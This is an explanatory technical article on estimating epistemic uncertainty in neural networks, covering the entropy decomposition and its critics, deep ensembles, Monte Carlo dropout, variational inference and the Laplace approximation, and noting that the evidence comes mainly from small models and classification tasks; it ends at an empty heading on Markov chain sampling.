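# Epistemic uncertainty in neural networks: why the methods were tested mainly on small models and question answering

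## What is epistemic uncertainty, and how is it given a number?

Epistemic uncertainty is the part of a model's uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge, and that more data or a better model could reduce. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from real variety in the outcomes and remains however much the model learns. The names come from the Greek *episteme*, knowledge, and the Latin *alea*, which Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025) translate as the rolling of dice in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*. Statisticians and engineers used the distinction before machine-learning researchers did. A 1996 paper by S. C. Hora, which machine-learning researchers still cite, took its example from hazardous waste management.

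The two kinds of uncertainty call for different responses. If a system is uncertain because it lacks a fact, it can look the fact up or decline to answer. Its developers can also collect more data, but none of these steps helps predict the roll of a fair die.

Most ways of estimating epistemic uncertainty run several versions of a neural network on the same input and treat disagreement among their outputs as a sign of missing knowledge. Researchers developed these methods largely on image classifiers and other fairly small networks, and later tests on language models mostly used questions with one correct answer. How much of this evidence applies to a large language model writing free text depends first on what the uncertainty estimate measures.

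### Two kinds of uncertainty

A language model takes a piece of text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or a fragment of one) that might come next. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the two kinds of uncertainty with a Swedish lake. After "Vänern is the largest lake in", the next word is largely fixed, so a model that spreads its probability over several countries lacks a fact. After "Vänern is", many words could follow, such as "a", "the" or "located", so even a perfect model of the language would have to spread its probability.

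Even the example that should have no real variety has a little, because "Sweden" is the obvious continuation but "Scandinavia" and "the European Union" would also be true. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores such mixtures of epistemic uncertainty and real variety.

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the same contrast with a borrowed example from weather forecasting. A forecaster can be quite certain that the chance of rain is 50%, a figure that describes the weather. She can also put the chance at 20% but have little confidence in that figure because she has little data. That doubt reflects the limits of her own knowledge.

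Whether uncertainty counts as chance or as a lack of knowledge depends on what one holds fixed. A coin toss is the standard example of chance, but Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that anyone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the face better than by guessing, and the uncertainty would then count as a lack of knowledge. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) likewise treats the distinction as a modelling convention, not a property of the data.

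Nguyen-Hien and colleagues give the example of asking a language model to "Write a post announcing a new post-doc position". Acceptable posts differ in length and tone, and further training would not change that, so this variety is usually considered aleatoric. But asking the user one question might remove most of it. Hou and colleagues (2024) called this sort of uncertainty aleatoric and proposed reducing it by asking for clarification. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object that aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible by definition. They would call uncertainty epistemic if any available experiment, including a question to the user, could reduce it. The narrower usage, which counts only uncertainty that more data or a better model could reduce, is more common.

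### Entropy and the decomposition

To turn any of this into a number, researchers usually start from entropy, which measures how spread out a probability distribution is:

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum runs over all possible outcomes x, and the base-2 logarithm gives entropy in bits. A certain outcome has an entropy of 0 bits, a fair coin toss has 1 bit, and a choice among four equally likely options has 2 bits. For a language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the maximum entropy for the next token is about 15 bits, which it reaches only if it gives every token the same probability.

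Now take an ensemble, that is, several models that perform the same task, each of them a member. The standard decomposition of its uncertainty is:

H[mean prediction] = mean of H[each prediction] + mutual information

The left side is the total uncertainty. Researchers read the first term on the right as aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information as epistemic uncertainty. If one member were exactly right about the probabilities, the only uncertainty left would be chance, and that member's entropy would measure it. Since nobody knows which member to trust, the first term averages the entropies of all the members. The mutual information is the amount by which uncertainty about the answer would fall, on average, if one learned which member to believe. It is also the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another) of the members' predictions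 from their mean, so it is zero exactly when all the members agree.

A yes/no question and two members are enough to see it work. All uncertainties in the table are in bits.

| Probability of "yes" from each member | Mean | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 90% and 10% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 100% and 0% | 50% | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
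| 90% and 90% | 90% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

The 0.47 is the entropy in bits of a 90/10 split (0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322). In the second row both members have that entropy, so their average is also 0.47, and the other 0.53 bits of the total come from their disagreement.

The first three rows have the same mean and the same total, so the entropy of a single prediction cannot separate the two kinds of uncertainty. The 50% alone doesn't show whether two members agreed on a toss-up or contradicted each other. A single network has the same limitation because it outputs only one distribution. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) makes the point formally. A single distribution represents the probabilities as precisely known, so the predictor's epistemic uncertainty is 0 by construction. A language model could have 3 bits of entropy after "Vänern is the largest lake in" because it lacks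 a fact, and also 3 bits after "Vänern is" because the sentence can continue in many ways.

As the last row shows, this approach cannot detect a mistake that all the members share. If both members give "yes" a probability of 90% and the correct answer is "no", the epistemic term is still zero because the members agree.

### Disputes over the decomposition

The most detailed criticism comes from Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. They accept the mathematics but doubt that the two terms should be called aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. If someone knows nothing about a bent coin and considers every bias, from always tails to always heads, equally plausible, the formula gives 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty and 0.72 bits of aleatoric uncertainty, though one would expect nearly all of it to be epistemic. The formula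 gives the maximum epistemic uncertainty, 1.00 bits, to someone who is sure that the coin either always lands heads or always lands tails, as in the third row of the table, even though that person knows much more about the coin. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict among hypotheses rather than ignorance.

If the person learned the coin's true bias, the next toss would still be uncertain by 0.72 bits on average, so 0.28 correctly measures how much that knowledge would help predict one toss. But it is a poor measure of how little the person knows, and much of the dispute comes from using one word for both quantities.

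Wimmer and colleagues also object to adding the two terms. The aleatoric term is an average over ensemble members whose predictions may all be poor, so it only estimates the true randomness and depends on the ignorance that the epistemic term should capture. They checked this with ensembles of ten networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The estimated aleatoric uncertainty was high with few training images and fell as they added more, although the photographs were no less ambiguous. In another experiment they lowered the resolution of the images, at one setting to about 3 × 3 pixels. Accuracy fell sharply, but the epistemic estimate mostly stayed flat and very low. This is weaker evidence than the sample-size result, because one can argue that a blurred image is simply ambiguous.

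Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested the separation at a larger scale, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. They computed both terms for every image, using twelve methods that yield a spread of predictions, and measured the rank correlation between the terms. A rank correlation of 1 means that two scores put the images in the same order, and a value near 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The correlations ranged from 0.78 to 0.99, and at the high end the two terms ordered the images almost identically.

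Some correlation is expected, because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data, which raises epistemic uncertainty. Using a related decomposition, Mucsányi and colleagues put this unavoidable correlation at 0.45 at most. They also paired an ordinary network's output with a separate measure of how far an image lies from the training images, and these two scores had a correlation of only 0.15. So the entanglement comes largely from the formula, although their evidence covers only two image classification datasets.

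In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) call the division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty incoherent, because researchers have used the two terms for at least six different quantities. They treat mutual information as an estimate, often a poor one, of how much a model's uncertainty would fall with unlimited data. Other researchers drop the entropy formula. Some compare ensemble members with each other in pairs instead of with their mean. Lahlou and colleagues equate epistemic uncertainty with excess error, or reducible loss, which is the part of a model's prediction error above the minimum that the data allow.

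Defenders of mutual information mostly argue that it is useful. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, argues that it has strong empirical support and captures the core idea of how much more data could reduce the uncertainty. Some of that support comes from Bickford Smith and colleagues themselves. In active learning, where a program chooses which examples people should label next, they found that selecting by mutual information gave better examples than selecting by total entropy, even where total entropy better estimated the long-run gain. Their explanation is that mutual information tracks how much the next few examples will reveal about the model's parameters, which is nearly all that active learning requires.

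Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, who had co-written the critique with Wimmer, replied to it in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025). They found that mutual information was the best of the measures they compared for spotting unfamiliar inputs, but that a different measure did better in active learning. They also found that total uncertainty is the right choice when a system has to decide which questions to leave unanswered.

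A score can therefore estimate ignorance poorly and still rank inputs usefully. But some of the objections concern the ranking itself. For example, the person who knows nothing about the coin gets a lower epistemic score than the one who has narrowed it down to two possibilities. The experimental results are also mixed. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, 2024) reports limitations of epistemic measures on unfamiliar inputs, and Mucsányi and colleagues often got better results on such inputs from scores that do not measure disagreement. One has to check for each task whether the ranking is good enough.

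### How researchers test an uncertainty score

*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022) notes that epistemic uncertainty is not a property of the data, so there is no "ground truth" to compare an estimate with. Researchers therefore test estimates indirectly, by checking whether they help with some other task.

One test of an epistemic score uses out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the model's training data. A good score should be higher on these inputs, because training should have taught the model less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues mixed ordinary ImageNet photographs with an equal number of artificially corrupted ones and measured how well each score separated the two.

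The usual measure of success is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case, here a corrupted photograph, above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Suppose two corrupted images score 0.8 and 0.4, and two ordinary ones score 0.5 and 0.1. The corrupted image scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Only the order counts, so doubling every score would change nothing. In the ImageNet test, the worst method reached 0.675. The best method was tuned on the same kind of corruption it was tested on, and its advantage disappeared when the corruption became more severe.

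The AUROC can also be calculated with wrong answers as the positive cases, to test whether uncertainty predicts error. On this test, most methods in the same benchmark scored within 0.014 of an ordinary network. A model can be wrong because it lacks knowledge or because the case is inherently uncertain, so the test rewards good estimates of total uncertainty and shows little about how well a method separates the two causes.

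Calibration is different from ranking errors well. A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so about 70% of the answers to which it gives 70% should be correct. A model that is right 60% of the time and gives every answer 60% is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC for spotting errors is 0.5, no better than chance. In the ImageNet benchmark, two methods that ranked errors no better than the ordinary network were far better calibrated. Calibration also doesn't separate the two kinds of uncertainty, because a forecaster who gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads is calibrated even though no knowledge is missing.

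### Closed-form and open-ended tasks

All of these tests require marking the model's output, which is easy only for some tasks. In closed-form question answering, the answer is one of a few listed options or a short string that a program can check. In open-ended generation, the model writes free text, and many outputs are acceptable.

Ahdritz and colleagues observe that uncertainty about a question with one known answer is "effectively always epistemic". If they are right, total entropy already measures epistemic uncertainty on such questions, and a method can do well on them without separating it from other kinds of uncertainty. But entropy can also come from an ambiguous question or from different wordings of the same answer, since a model may divide its probability between "Sweden" and "the Kingdom of Sweden".

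In free text, the aleatoric part is large almost everywhere. A model that knows everything about Vänern will still have high entropy at the start of a sentence about it. Total entropy is therefore a poor measure of ignorance, so the decomposition is needed, and the lack of an answer key becomes a serious obstacle. An experimenter can mark "Norway" as a wrong answer, but it is much less clear what to mark as wrong in one of fifty reasonable paragraphs about a lake. For this reason, Ahdritz and colleagues had to use a much larger model as a substitute for the truth.

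## How do ensembles of networks measure ignorance?

The members of an ensemble must differ for their disagreement to be informative, because near copies of one network would agree even about things none of them had learned. The standard way to get members that differ is to train the same network several times from different random starting weights, which produces a deep ensemble. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed this method in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* as a simpler alternative to Bayesian neural networks, which learn a probability distribution over their weights and usually took more work to build and train.

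### The algorithm

The procedure needs almost no change to ordinary training:

1. Choose a network that outputs probabilities, and a loss that is lowest on average when the network reports the true probabilities. The usual loss for classifiers, minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, has this property.
2. Make several copies of the network (five by default) and give each its own random starting weights.
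3. Train every copy separately on the whole training set, shuffling the examples differently each time.
4. Run all the copies on a new input and average their probabilities. This average is the ensemble's prediction.
5. Measure how far the separate predictions lie from the average.

For the last step, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues use the mutual information multiplied by the number of members.

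Earlier ensembles, such as random forests, often trained each member on a random resample of the data. A resample drawn with replacement contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling made their networks worse. Random starting weights and shuffling the data gave enough variety. The researchers also tried training on slightly altered inputs, which was optional and helped on some datasets.

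The method also works when the answer is a number. Each member outputs a mean and a variance, and the variance of the ensemble's prediction is the average of the members' variances plus the variance of their means. If two members predict 10 and 14, each with a variance of 1, the total is 1 + 4 = 5. The 1 is the members' estimate of the noise in the data, and the 4 comes from the difference between their predictions.

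### Why members disagree away from the data

Training mostly constrains what a network does on the training examples. Suppose the data are three points, (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The function f(x) = x fits them perfectly, and so does g(x) = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2). The two functions differ by less than 0.4 between x = 0 and x = 2, but by 60 at x = 5.

A large network usually has far more weights than the data can determine, so a huge number of different solutions fit the data, and the random start helps decide which one training finds. In *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, Wilson and Izmailov (2020) explain that epistemic uncertainty grows as inputs get further from the data because the solutions consistent with the data become more varied there. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues illustrated this with 20 noisy points from a cubic curve. Five networks gave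 better uncertainty estimates than one, especially far from the points.

But the members won't necessarily diverge, because they share an architecture and a training set and can all extrapolate in the same way. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained an ensemble on handwritten digits and then showed it letters, the members agreed most on "I", which looks like a 1, even though "I" was as new to them as every other letter.

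### The original tests

The first numerical tests were regressions on ten standard datasets, on subjects such as house prices, concrete and wine. Each ensemble had five networks, each with a single hidden layer of 50 units, or 100 for the two largest datasets. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues mainly compared the ensembles with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network several times with random units switched off. They scored the methods by negative log-likelihood, which penalises a prediction for giving low probability to what happened. On a dataset about energy use, the ensemble scored 1.38 and dropout 1.99 (lower is better). The ensemble did better or about as well on most of the other datasets. But its point predictions were sometimes less accurate, including on the energy data, perhaps because its networks were trained for likelihood rather than squared error.

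The image tests used larger networks. The test on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, used a network with three hidden layers of 200 units each. The test on SVHN, which contains photographed house numbers, used a convolutional network, the usual design for images. The largest test used the Inception network on ImageNet, where a single network misclassified 22.2% of the photographs, an ensemble of five misclassified 19.1% and an ensemble of ten misclassified 18.7%. This test did not include a comparison with dropout because it would have required too much computation at that size.

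Averaging guarantees some of this improvement. For the standard losses, the loss of the averaged prediction cannot exceed the members' average loss, as *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) explains in a study of ensembles for El Niño forecasting. If two members give the correct answer probabilities of 90% and 10%, their losses are 0.15 and 3.32 bits, with an average of 1.74. The averaged prediction gives that answer 50%, for a loss of 1 bit. So a better likelihood alone does not show that the members disagree on the right inputs.

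The tests on unfamiliar classes come closer to showing that. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues showed letters to digit classifiers, CIFAR-10 photographs to house-number classifiers, and the rest of ImageNet to a network trained only on its dogs. They measured total uncertainty, the entropy of the averaged prediction. On the letters, this entropy rose much faster with added ensemble members than with added dropout runs, and dropout remained very confident about some letters. Adding members changes their average individual entropy only by chance, so the rise must have come from disagreement between them.

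### Ensembles on shifted data

Much of the method's reputation rests on a comparison by Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, who tested seven methods on data that drifted away from the training set:

- an ordinary network;
- temperature scaling, which adjusts an ordinary network's confidence using held-out examples;
- Monte Carlo dropout;
- an ensemble of ten networks;
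- variational inference, which learns a mean and a spread for the weights;
- two cheaper versions that apply dropout or variational inference only to the last layer.

"Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?" tested networks on rotated and shifted MNIST digits, and on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images with 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, each at five strengths. It also tested networks that predict whether someone will click on an ad, using a dataset of 37 million examples and replacing a growing share of the category values with random ones.

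Every method got worse as the shift increased, but ensembles usually performed best. The Brier score, one of the measures used, is based on the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, so lower is better. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images the median score was 0.299 for the ensemble, 0.349 for dropout, 0.363 for variational inference and 0.425 for the ordinary network. On ImageNet the ensemble scored 0.667 and the ordinary network 0.733, while dropout did worse than both at 0.754. Temperature scaling calibrated the networks well on familiar data but failed under strong shift.

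The ensemble's lead was less consistent for calibration. On CIFAR-10, the median gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.037 for the ensemble and 0.034 for dropout. The ensemble did better on the harder corruptions, with a 75th-percentile gap of 0.110 against dropout's 0.174. On the advertising data, the ensemble's median gap was slightly worse than the ordinary network's, and dropout had the better Brier score once Ovadia and colleagues randomised more than 60% of the category values. Variational inference did best on shifted MNIST digits, despite having the lowest accuracy on unshifted ones, but it was hard to train on anything larger. A ranking from MNIST alone would have been misleading even for CIFAR-10, itself a small image dataset.

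Ovadia and colleagues used text too, but only for classification. They trained a network to assign messages to ten of the topics in 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts from online discussion groups. The network was a one-layer LSTM with 32 units, which reads text one word at a time. A standard layer of that size has about 21,000 weights, and the table of word vectors that feeds it has another 3.8 million. The network classified 95.5% of messages on the familiar topics correctly. The unfamiliar input was messages on the other ten topics and sentences from the One Billion Word Benchmark, which was made for testing language models. For every text, the output was ten probabilities, one per familiar topic. Only the ensemble had consistently higher entropy on the messages about other topics.

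These scores again concern total uncertainty, not the epistemic part alone. An ensemble of ten networks needs ten times the computation and storage of one network, and the first five provided most of the gain.

### Why separate random starts give more variety

Ensembles beat Bayesian methods, which was puzzling because Bayesian methods had the stronger theory. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) looked for the reason in the loss landscape, which is the training loss as a function of all the network's weights. The landscape contains many basins of low loss, and each training run from a random start ends up in one of them. Dropout and most of the Bayesian approximations that need little compute start from one trained network and sample variations around it, so all their samples come from the same basin.

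Distance between weights is a poor guide to whether two networks differ. Swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes the weights but not the function the network computes. Fort and colleagues therefore compared predictions, counting how often two networks gave the same image different labels. They trained three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90%, and then sampled around the trained solutions by stepping in random directions, by using dropout, and by drawing from two bell-shaped distributions fitted to the weights from late in training. The samples could lie far from the original weights and still make much the same predictions. Networks trained from different starting weights reached similar accuracy but made clearly different predictions.

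Disagreement between networks means little on its own, because a damaged network also disagrees with a good one. Fort and colleagues plotted disagreement against accuracy and found that separately trained networks offered the best combination of the two. The advantage was larger on harder datasets and with stronger networks, up to a 50-layer network on ImageNet.

They also showed the CIFAR-10 networks photographs of house numbers, which are unlike anything in the training data, and measured disagreement with a quantity proportional to the mutual information. The values were:

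| How the five networks were obtained | Disagreement on house numbers |
|---|---|
| Separate random starts | 0.384 |
| Random directions around one solution | 0.155 |
| Different moments of one training run | 0.153 |
| Low-rank bell-shaped distribution | 0.087 |
| Diagonal bell-shaped distribution | 0.034 |

None of these networks had learned anything about house numbers, so the low values underestimate their ignorance. We cannot tell from the figures whether 0.384 is high enough.

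A curved path of low loss can connect the basins of two trained networks, but the predictions change along the path. Two networks can therefore fit the training data equally well and still be useful as separate members of an ensemble.

Fort and colleagues separated the two sources of randomness, the starting weights and the order of the examples. Both added variety, but the starting weights added more. They also tested a sampling method that repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate so that a single run can visit several solutions, but it produced less variety than separate starts. Copies that begin from the same pretrained network, as is common with language models, lose the variety that comes from different starting weights unless some new random part replaces it.

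### The dispute over whether an ensemble is Bayesian

In a Bayesian account, epistemic uncertainty is the spread of the posterior, the probability distribution over a network's weights after the training data are taken into account. Bayes' rule gives it as

p(w | D) ∝ p(w) × p(D | w)

where w stands for the weights and D for the data. The prior, p(w), is the plausibility of each setting of the weights before any data, and p(D | w) is the probability that this setting gives to the data. The ideal prediction is an average over all possible settings, each weighted by its posterior probability. A deep ensemble averages a handful of settings and weights them equally.

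Lakshminarayanan and colleagues called their method non-Bayesian. Bayesian averaging assumes that one hypothesis is correct and spreads weight over several only until there is enough data to identify the correct one. An ensemble combines models into a more powerful model than any of its members, which can help even when none of them is correct.

Wilson and Izmailov disagree. They grant that some ensembles work that way, but a deep ensemble retrains a single architecture on the same data, so with enough data its members should settle on one hypothesis, as a posterior does. They also argue that the aim is an accurate average prediction, which does not require faithful samples from the posterior. A second sample that makes the same predictions as the first adds almost nothing, so a few networks from different basins can be more useful than many from the same basin. *The Case for Bayesian Deep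 Learning* (2020) therefore presents the results of Ovadia and colleagues as support for Bayesian methods.

Wilson and Izmailov tested whether an ensemble approximates the Bayesian prediction on a small artificial regression problem, where they could compute a close reference by combining 200 runs of a slow but accurate sampling method. An ensemble of 50 networks came closer to this reference than variational inference, which was far too confident in the gaps between clusters of data. This is good evidence that an ensemble can approximate the Bayesian prediction, but only for a problem small enough to have such a reference. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) supports the same interpretation by treating the ensemble as a posterior concentrated at a few points, each a locally most probable setting of the weights.

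*Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* (2021) objects that an ensemble can visit several basins without sampling them in the right proportions. Suppose 90% of the posterior probability lies in one basin and 10% in another, but random starts lead to each equally often. The ensemble will then give them equal weight, however many members it has. As a remedy, the paper proposes adding a term to training that pushes the members apart. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) describes the term's purpose as keeping members from collapsing into the same solution.

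*A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods* (Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2023) also introduces ensembles whose members interact during training, and proves that these converge to a well-defined optimum. According to *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, such principled versions have not beaten plain ensembles in practice.

Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, reach the opposite conclusion by choosing the prior from the data. If the prior can take any form, the one that makes the data most probable puts all its weight on the settings that fit the data best. These settings all fit equally well, so Bayes' rule leaves their weights unchanged and the posterior equals the prior. An ensemble of best-fitting networks is then an exact Bayesian average. This doesn't contradict Wild and colleagues, who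 fix the prior in advance.

The proof assumes that training reaches the best possible fit, and Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues concede that such a prior may be too strong. A single best-fitting network also satisfies the proof's conditions, even though its epistemic uncertainty is zero. Proving that an ensemble is Bayesian in this sense therefore does not show that its members disagree enough.

### What the founding studies tested

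Gillis and Trappenberg still rate deep ensembles as the gold standard in their 2026 survey, but that reputation comes from tests on a narrow range of tasks. In the three founding experimental studies, the networks predicted a single number or chose among at most 1,000 classes, and none generated text.

| Study | Task | Network | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakshminarayanan and colleagues | Ten regression datasets | One hidden layer, 50 or 100 units | A number with a variance |
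| Lakshminarayanan and colleagues | MNIST digits | Three hidden layers of 200 units | One of 10 classes |
| Lakshminarayanan and colleagues | SVHN house numbers | Convolutional network | One of 10 classes |
| Lakshminarayanan and colleagues | ImageNet photographs | Inception | One of 1,000 classes |
| Ovadia and colleagues | MNIST digits | LeNet, a small convolutional network | One of 10 classes |
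| Ovadia and colleagues | CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs | 20 and 50 layers | One of 10 or 1,000 classes |
| Ovadia and colleagues | Newsgroup messages | One-layer LSTM, 32 units | One of 10 topics |
| Ovadia and colleagues | Advertising clicks | Three hidden layers, about 1,450 to 2,570 units each | Click or no click |
| Ovadia and colleagues | Bacterial DNA | Convolutional network, 1,000 filters | One of 10 classes |
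| Fort and colleagues | CIFAR-10 photographs | Two small convolutional networks and one of 20 layers | One of 10 classes |
| Fort and colleagues | CIFAR-100 and ImageNet photographs | 20 and 50 layers | One of 100 or 1,000 classes |

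## What do dropout and other Bayesian approximations compute, and can they be trusted?

Unlike deep ensembles, most Bayesian methods are designed to approximate a neural network's posterior. No practical method computes it exactly, and each approximation has different errors.

### Why nobody computes the exact posterior

Written out in full, Bayes' rule for weights w and training data D is

p(w | D) = p(D | w) × p(w) / p(D)

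The numerator is easy to calculate for any one setting of the weights, by running the network on the training examples. The denominator is the hard part, because it averages over every possible setting:

p(D) = ∫ p(D | w) p(w) dw

Predicting the output y for a new input x takes a second integral of the same kind:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Both integrals have exact formulas for a linear model with Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise and a Gaussian prior, but not for a neural network. On the Boston house prices dataset, a standard regression benchmark with 13 input variables, a network with a single hidden layer of 50 units has 751 weights. Trying every combination of ten values per weight would take 10^751 evaluations. Drawing random weights from the prior is little better, because almost all of the draws fit the data badly and contribute very little to the integrals.

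### Variational inference

Variational inference replaces the integral with an optimisation problem. Given a network, a prior and the training data, it searches a family of simple distributions over the weights for the member q closest to the posterior, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The usual family, called mean-field, gives every weight its own independent Gaussian, so the result is a mean and a spread for each weight. One can then draw any number of networks from q and average their predictions.

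It may seem odd that one can get close to a distribution that one can't compute. But p(D) is the same whatever q is, so it drops out of the search. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) work through the algebra in their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* and arrive at this loss:

loss(q) = KL(q ‖ prior) − average of log p(D | w) over weights drawn from q

The second term rewards weights that fit the data, while the first keeps q near the prior. In a common version of the method, Bayes by Backprop, a training step goes as follows:

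1. Draw a random number ε from a standard Gaussian for each weight, and set the weight to μ + σε, where μ is its current mean and σ its current spread.
2. Run the network with these weights and compute its error on a batch of examples.
3. Add a penalty for distance from the prior. For a standard Gaussian prior it is ½(μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1) per weight.
4. Adjust every μ and σ by gradient descent.

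The penalty is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, and it grows without limit as σ approaches zero, which keeps the spread from shrinking to zero. The error term is a sum over all training examples, so with more data it outweighs the penalty and the spreads can narrow.

The main problem is the assumption that the weights are independent. In a network, a change in one weight can often offset a change in another, leaving the output nearly unchanged. Suppose two weights each have a true standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The closest independent Gaussians, by this measure, have standard deviations of only 0.44. This form of the divergence heavily penalises q for placing probability where the posterior has almost none, so q shrinks to fit inside the narrow region where the posterior is high. For the same reason, q tends to settle on one peak of the posterior and miss the others.

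### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a way to reduce overfitting. It sets the outputs of randomly chosen units to zero at every training step and is normally turned off after training. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on at prediction time. The user runs the same input through the network T times, takes the average output as the prediction, and treats the variation between runs as epistemic uncertainty. When the output is a number, the user also adds a constant to the variance to account for noise in the data. The method needs only a network already trained with dropout, which explains much of its popularity.

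The argument that this is Bayesian has four steps:

1. Switching off a unit has the same effect as setting all the weights leading out of it to zero. Random dropout therefore amounts to drawing the weights from a distribution q, whose parameters are the trained weights.
2. Variational inference with this q needs the average log-likelihood under q. A single random pattern of switches per training example gives an unbiased estimate of it, and that is what dropout training already computes.
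3. The term for distance from the prior reduces, approximately, to a multiple of the squared weights. This has the same form as weight decay, a penalty that most people add to the training loss anyway.
4. The sum of the two terms is the ordinary dropout loss, so anyone who trains with dropout and weight decay has been doing variational inference.

The posterior in question belongs to a deep Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that is built up in layers.

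Step 3 has a mathematical flaw. According to *Variational Bayesian dropout pitfalls and fixes* (2018), the objective is ill-defined because dropout's q is singular relative to the true posterior. A network with 100 units that can drop out has 2^100 on/off patterns, so q covers only a finite number of weight settings. A posterior with a smooth density gives any finite set of settings a probability of zero, which makes the divergence between q and the posterior infinite. The link to variational inference is therefore looser than the four steps suggest. This flaw alone doesn't make the resulting uncertainty estimates bad, and experiments are needed to test how good they are.

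Gal and Ghahramani's experiments were small. In one, they trained networks of four or five hidden layers, with 1,024 units each, on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa, then predicted values beyond the end of the record. With dropout switched off, the network gave a clearly wrong value for a distant date and no indication of uncertainty. With dropout on, the prediction was still wrong, but the spread of predictions grew with distance from the data. This held for networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. With tanh units, whose output levels off, the spread stayed bounded at any distance. The uncertainty far from the data therefore depended on the type of unit, a design choice unrelated to how much the network had learned.

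They trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST with dropout only before its last layer, then showed it a digit 1 rotated in twelve steps. The network classified the first images as 1, two in the middle as 5, and the rest as 7. Over 100 runs, the outputs for the two images classified as 5 varied greatly, although single runs could be very confident.

Gal and Ghahramani also used the ten regression datasets on which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues later tested ensembles, again mostly with a single hidden layer of 50 units. Dropout had a better likelihood than two other Bayesian approximations on all ten. On the Boston data, its average log-likelihood (higher is better) was −2.46, against −2.57 for probabilistic backpropagation and −2.90 for an older form of variational inference. But when they set the dropout rate to zero, they got −2.59. A network with no epistemic spread had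 nearly matched a specialised Bayesian method, so this benchmark is a weak test of how well a method estimates epistemic uncertainty. The dropout rates were also only 5% or 0.5%. At the lower rate, more than three-quarters of the runs would drop none of the 50 hidden units.

### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation also starts from an ordinary trained network. Training with weight decay finds a most probable setting of the weights, w*, at the bottom of a valley in the loss. Near the bottom the valley is roughly a parabola. For a single weight,

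loss(w) ≈ loss(w*) + ½ h (w − w*)²

where h is the curvature. If the loss is minus the logarithm of the posterior, up to a constant, then the posterior near w* is a Gaussian with variance 1/h. In a steep valley the data determine the weight closely, and in a flat one they leave it free.

If a model's only weight estimates some quantity from n measurements, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5, the curvature is n/25. With 100 measurements the curvature is 4, so the weight's standard deviation is 0.5. With 10,000 measurements it falls to 0.05. These standard deviations are exact if the prior is flat.

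In a real network the curvature is a matrix with a row and a column for each weight, so a million weights would need a trillion entries. Gillis and Trappenberg note that modern versions of the method simplify the matrix or cover only the last layer, and that both kinds can be added to a network after training. Researchers have since applied Laplace and variational methods to adapters, small sets of extra weights trained on top of a frozen language model.

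The Laplace approximation depends entirely on the shape of the loss around one solution. If the loss there isn't close to a parabola, the Gaussian has the wrong shape. The approximation also ignores solutions in other valleys of the loss. A mean-field variational fit can likewise produce an independent Gaussian for each weight, but it chooses the means and spreads by minimising the divergence from the posterior, whereas Laplace uses the solution as the mean and takes the spreads from the curvature there.

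### Markov chain sampling

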